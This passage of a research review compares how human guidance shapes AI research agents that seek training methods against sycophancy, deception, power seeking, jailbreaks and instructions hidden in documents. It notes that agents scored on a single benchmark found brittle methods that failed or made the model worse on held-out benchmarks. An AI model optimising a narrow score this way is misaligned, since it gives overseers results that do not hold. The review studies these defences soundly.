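The agents without a proposal also had plenty of help from human research. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up the methods they found, with instructions for reproducing them. Every team read this survey. According to the paper, the experiment therefore tests whether a person or an agent should choose the starting idea, not whether human ideas are useful.

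The agents often arrived at the same ideas as the researchers on their own, and a proposal adds little if the agents would soon have thought of it. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method were both built on training a model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favored the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

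Losing variety did not obviously harm the teams' results. Across ten faults, how widely a team explored did not correlate with how well it did. On two of the faults, agents that had converged mostly on supervised fine-tuning still switched to preference training about halfway through, when preference training began to score better.

### Why the two studies may disagree

An agent given a vague direction has many things to try, so one failure is no reason to abandon the direction. It can drop a full proposal more easily, because it can implement the proposal, see that another method on the shared leaderboard scores higher, and move on. In Derex and Boyd's experiment with people, some groups similarly lost their variety of approaches once their members could see a better-scoring path.

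The problems also differed. Weak-to-strong training is an open problem with few established methods, while researchers have published many ways to reduce sycophancy or resist jailbreaks. Agents that start with a survey of good methods need less human guidance on where to look. The later study also used a newer model, which may have been better at choosing its own starting point.

The two studies also measure variety somewhat differently, so 1.9 bits in one is not equivalent to 1.9 bits in the other. Wen and colleagues compared what different agents were working on at the same moment, using eleven families. The jailbreak experiment measured variety across eleven successive proposals from a whole team, using eight families.

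The earlier result could also be partly luck, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each condition. Their error bands show how much the agents within a team varied, but they are little help in predicting how a second team would have done, especially when the agents were reading each other's findings. Chance variation was large in a system built by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. When they removed parts of it, single runs differed by six to nine percentage points, but repeated runs of the same system differed by even more.

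An experiment with seven teams per condition would show whether the directions helped, and would cost roughly $250,000 at Wen and colleagues' prices. Until someone runs it, the finding that full proposals made no difference is better supported than the finding about directions, but it applies to problems where the agents already had good methods to start from.

### Making agents persist

If the problem with varied starting points is that agents abandon them, requiring agents to keep them might help. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested such a requirement in Station, a simulated research community of six agents. An AI supervisor makes each agent propose its own direction and stick to it for a set period, with exceptions only for problems such as missing software. The agents also pause periodically to consider whether a human researcher would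 find their work important.

In one task, the agents had to find out whether a game-playing program forms internal plans. Du and Chung divided a published paper's findings on this question into eleven parts and withheld them from the agents. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the parts on average with both mechanisms in place and 57.9% without them, a difference of about two parts.

No person intervened during these runs. The guidance came from AI systems following rules that people had designed. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so the effect of the supervisor alone is unknown. The rule guides how long an agent pursues an idea, but not which idea it pursues. The score counts agreement with what human researchers had already found, so it can't show whether persistence also leads to discoveries that people would have missed.

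### Requiring novelty

People can also ask agents for ideas unlike existing ones without suggesting any themselves. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues did this for two faults, sycophancy and power seeking. An AI judge with web access rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100. The agents could train a model only if the proposal scored above 60, but they could resubmit as often as they liked.

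For sycophancy, the winning method scored 64 for novelty with the filter and 39 without it. For power seeking, the scores were 66 and 42. The human proposals scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking. Some increase was inevitable, because the final novelty ratings came from a panel that included the same model as the filter. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking.

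The researchers then put the winning methods through a behavioural audit, in which another AI model invents situations meant to provoke the fault. The novel method against power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method against sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, even though it had scored higher on the benchmarks. Because there was only one filtered search per fault, the results show that demanding novelty can lead agents to good methods they would otherwise have missed, but not how often it does.

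### Restricting the method or the target

Some guidance rules options out. In another experiment on sycophancy, agents that could use any training method closed 26.4% of the distance to a perfect score. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed only 4.5%, although they could build any training data and made more proposals than any other team. When the researchers also allowed a KL penalty, the figure rose to 18.7%.

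Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. Supervised fine-tuning was also the most common choice across the project, at 56% of all proposals. A person who prescribed it would have made a conventional choice and, on this problem, missed most of the improvement.

People also guide agents by choosing what to measure. When one team tried to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, the researchers scored the team on a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two similar benchmarks not used for scoring, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on one benchmark, had the same problem. Although the agents were free to try any method, scoring them on one benchmark led them to brittle ones.

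### What happened when people stepped in

Three projects kept detailed records of how people intervened in a long search. None had a control group, so the records can show what happened after an intervention but not what would have happened without it.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent about ten weeks redesigning an image classifier. It ran roughly a hundred experiments, one at a time. The prescribed workflow was to keep a change if accuracy improved and otherwise undo it.

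Before the last phase, the researchers asked the agent for bolder ideas and listed five example directions. The agent's next 18 hypotheses included versions of all five, and these made up much of what it tried. Only two of the 18 hypotheses improved the classifier. The larger improvement, from 77.65% to 77.91% accuracy, used low-rank factorisation, which was one of the listed examples.

Merely mentioning a direction had much less effect. The agent's original instructions had also listed possible directions, including sparse attention and state-space layers, which later appeared among the five examples. The agent did not try them and kept testing ideas close to its most recent success. It apparently tried them only when the researchers listed them again and required bold hypotheses.

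Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for most of this caution. A rule that undoes every change that doesn't help immediately prevents an agent from accepting a temporary loss, returning to an earlier design or combining two ideas that fail separately. That would trap a search on a local peak, like the searcher at 00 in the earlier example. After the low-rank success, the agent tried five small variations on it, and all failed. It wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another variation.

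After a bold idea failed, the agent kept to small changes for several turns even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt, so the workflow can't fully explain its behavior. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't try a second workflow, so they relied on judgment to separate the workflow's influence from the agent's own tendencies.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a program that predicts another model's decisions from information about its internal workings. The agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours. After 21 experiments had brought little progress, the researchers told it to "try more radical approaches". It responded by automatically generating simple candidate rules, an approach the researchers had not suggested. This produced the first version to beat the best existing method in their main development test.

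They tried again after 49 experiments, asking the agent for ground-breaking ideas. It spent four and a half hours on new sources of information about the model, all of which made the predictions worse. They also encouraged it to test a technique it had considered and set aside, which didn't help either. One of the three nudges was followed by an improvement.

Even the successful nudge may have helped less than it seems. It came almost three hours after the previous breakthrough. Later in the search, the agent went more than three and a half hours between breakthroughs, and then almost seven, apparently reaching the next one without a nudge both times. People tend to step in when progress has stalled, and some stalls would have ended soon anyway.

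The third record comes from *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 AI workers shared a record of their experiments for nearly 12 days. Their task was to set the weights of a new language model using 141 existing models, without training it on any data. Nobody assigned the work. After five days, more than a third of all activity was in one cluster of similar ideas, and progress had almost stopped.

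The researchers changed the server to show which ideas were crowded and which were neglected. The same day, they gave eight of the workers a new prompt telling them to favour neglected ideas if the largest cluster held more than 30% of the activity. The next day, 86% of those workers' reports mentioned the new information, up from less than 1%. Within hours, one of these workers had explored a neglected part of the model and set a new record.

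The prompt and the server changed together, so we can't tell from the record which mattered more. The other five workers also began to mention the new information, but more gradually. Their share rose from 26% to 66% in two days and then fell to 29%, which suggests making crowding visible had some effect by itself, though perhaps not a lasting one.

Whether the activity looked crowded also depended on the similarity threshold. The largest cluster held more than a third of the activity at the threshold the researchers chose, but it would have held about 8% at the software's default. In that case, the new prompt would not have steered any work away from it.

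The benefit was small in any case. The workers had made about 98% of their total improvement in the first 18 scored attempts, on the first day. Their gains after the change made up about a third of one per cent of the total. Countering the crowding led to new methods, but by then there may have been little improvement left to find.

### AI ideas compared with human papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked at a much larger set of ideas. They gave AI systems groups of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power.

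Mean embedding distance within each area, a measure of breadth, was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers from the same areas, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less broad. The difference appeared in 11 of the 12 scientific fields, all but mathematics. Using several systems helps somewhat, since ideas from two different agent designs were further apart, at 0.572, but this closes about 40% of the gap with human papers, not all of it.

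The comparison is imperfect because the human papers came from many authors with their own interests, data and writing styles, while each AI system wrote thousands of ideas in one format. Some of the measured similarity may reflect writing style and format rather than scientific content.

Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers did, with distances of 0.322 and 0.410. But the AI systems had to start from all five papers, while a later human paper counted if it cited just one of them, so its authors might have been working on something else.

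The study never varied human guidance, so it can't show that guidance caused the narrowness. All the systems received human papers as a starting point and instructions to be novel. Without a comparison group that received neither, we can't tell whether the papers narrowed the systems' ideas or the instructions broadened them.

It does show that asking for novelty isn't enough to match human breadth. Agent Laboratory had the most emphatic instructions, which asked its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but they were also the most alike, with a breadth of only 0.541. Wen and colleagues' directed agents avoided this similarity because each had been told to explore a different direction.

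About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. A person could supply the questions and leave the methods to the agents, much as giving GPT-4o problems from students made its product ideas more varied. Nobody has yet tested whether this would close the gap in research.
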